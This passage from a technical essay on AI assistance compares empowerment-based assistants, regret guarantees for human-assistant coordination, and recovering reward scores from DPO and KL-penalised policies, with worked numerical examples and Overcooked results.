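Chan's retrospective also suggests why so few researchers have tested reuse. Assistance games were hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and by 2022 the standard approach was to train a reward model and optimize a policy against it. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, he adds that training the robot with a black-box method avoided the question of how to build human learning into a practical algorithm.

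Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, avoid estimating the person's goals altogether. Their assistant tries to increase the person's empowerment, meaning how much the person's actions affect what happens later. For a future state $g$, the training reward is approximately

$$r \approx \log \frac{P(g \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(g \mid s, a^R)},$$

up to a constant. The ratio measures how much the person's action $a^H$ changes the chance of reaching $g$. Suppose a person chooses equally often between two doors that lead to different rooms. Choosing a door raises the chance of reaching the room behind it from 50% to 100%, so the reward is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If both doors led to the same room, the choice would make no difference and the reward would be 0.

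The researchers learn this ratio from recorded behavior by training networks to match situations with the states that followed them. They then use the ratio as the reward for reinforcement learning. The table shows the average reward with a simulated person in three layouts of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

| Layout | Empowerment | Inferring the reward | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
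| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, the reward-inference method did much worse than random actions, so inferring a reward badly can be worse than not inferring one at all. But the researchers tested only one such method, and they did not test their assistant with real people.

The empowerment method contains a separate scorer, though it doesn't estimate what the person wants. A developer could use it to rank another assistant's actions in the same kitchen, but the score would measure the person's influence rather than the quality of the help. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them fewer options for vacations. An assistant that maximised their options might discourage the decision. The score also depends on how the person and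 the assistant currently behave, so it would need updating if either changed.

The learning guarantees that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published in July 2026 do not require the assistant to infer a reward function either. In each of $T$ rounds, the person sees their current preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The researchers measure how far the pair falls short of a fraction of the best fixed pair of policies:

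$$\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\Big)\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)}\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)}\big).$$

The fraction $1-1/e$ is about 63%. If the best fixed pair earns an average of 0.9 per round, the guaranteed average approaches about 0.57. The researchers prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction. The difficulty comes partly from the number of possible pairs of policies, which is $10^{20}$ with ten preferences and ten actions for each player.

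With the general method, the total shortfall grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand which sequences of the person's actions will stand for which assistant policies, the total grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds. Both results assume that the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on what the players do.

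These assistants can learn to help without being able to score alternative responses. They see the reward for the actions the two players took, but they can't work out what a different response would have earned because they never see the person's preference. A learning algorithm might store an average reward for each response to each human action, and a developer could read those averages. But the players develop their own code as they learn, with the person's actions serving as signals, so the averages would mean little for someone who used the same actions to signal something else.

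### The score hidden in a DPO policy

Direct preference optimization shows that a policy can sometimes double as a scorer. Rearranging the exact solution behind the DPO loss recovers a score from the policy:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x).$$

The left side can be computed from only the trained policy and its starting copy. In the earlier example with four answers and $\beta = 1$, the original scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are recovered as −1.55, −0.55, 0.45 and 1.45. The gaps between scores are correct, but every score is lower by $\log Z(x) \approx 1.55$.

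The recovered score can therefore rank answers for best-of-n or serve as a reward for training another policy. It is less reliable for filtering across prompts, because subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ removes any information in the original scores about how good each prompt's answers are overall.

DPO scores also tend to generalize less well than scores from separate reward models, according to the survey by Zhong and colleagues. On RM-Bench, the DPO-trained chat model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct averaged about 63% over the easy and hard pairings, against 68% for the best separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The two models differ in size and training data, so DPO may not explain the gap. DPO may be at a disadvantage because its score adds up changes in the probability of every token, which makes it sensitive to an answer's exact wording as well as its quality.

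The same approach could work for an assistance policy trained with a KL penalty. In a task with many steps, the log ratio gives the value of an action minus the value of the situation, $Q(h,a) - V(h)$, where both values include future penalties. This could rank actions that follow the same history. AssistanceZero does not provide such a score directly, because its policy head learns to imitate a search and has no fixed reference policy.

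The penalty also has to leave some probability on the worse actions. Suppose the pie robot's reference policy is equally likely to make the crust, bake an apple pie or throw out the flour, and the values of these actions are still 1, 1/3 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the trained robot would choose them 53%, 27% and 20% of the time. A developer could recover the full ranking from these probabilities, but the robot would throw out the flour a fifth of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would make the crust 99.9% of the time. The developer could still recover the ranking in principle, but only from probabilities as small as 0.005%, which a real network may not have learned accurately.
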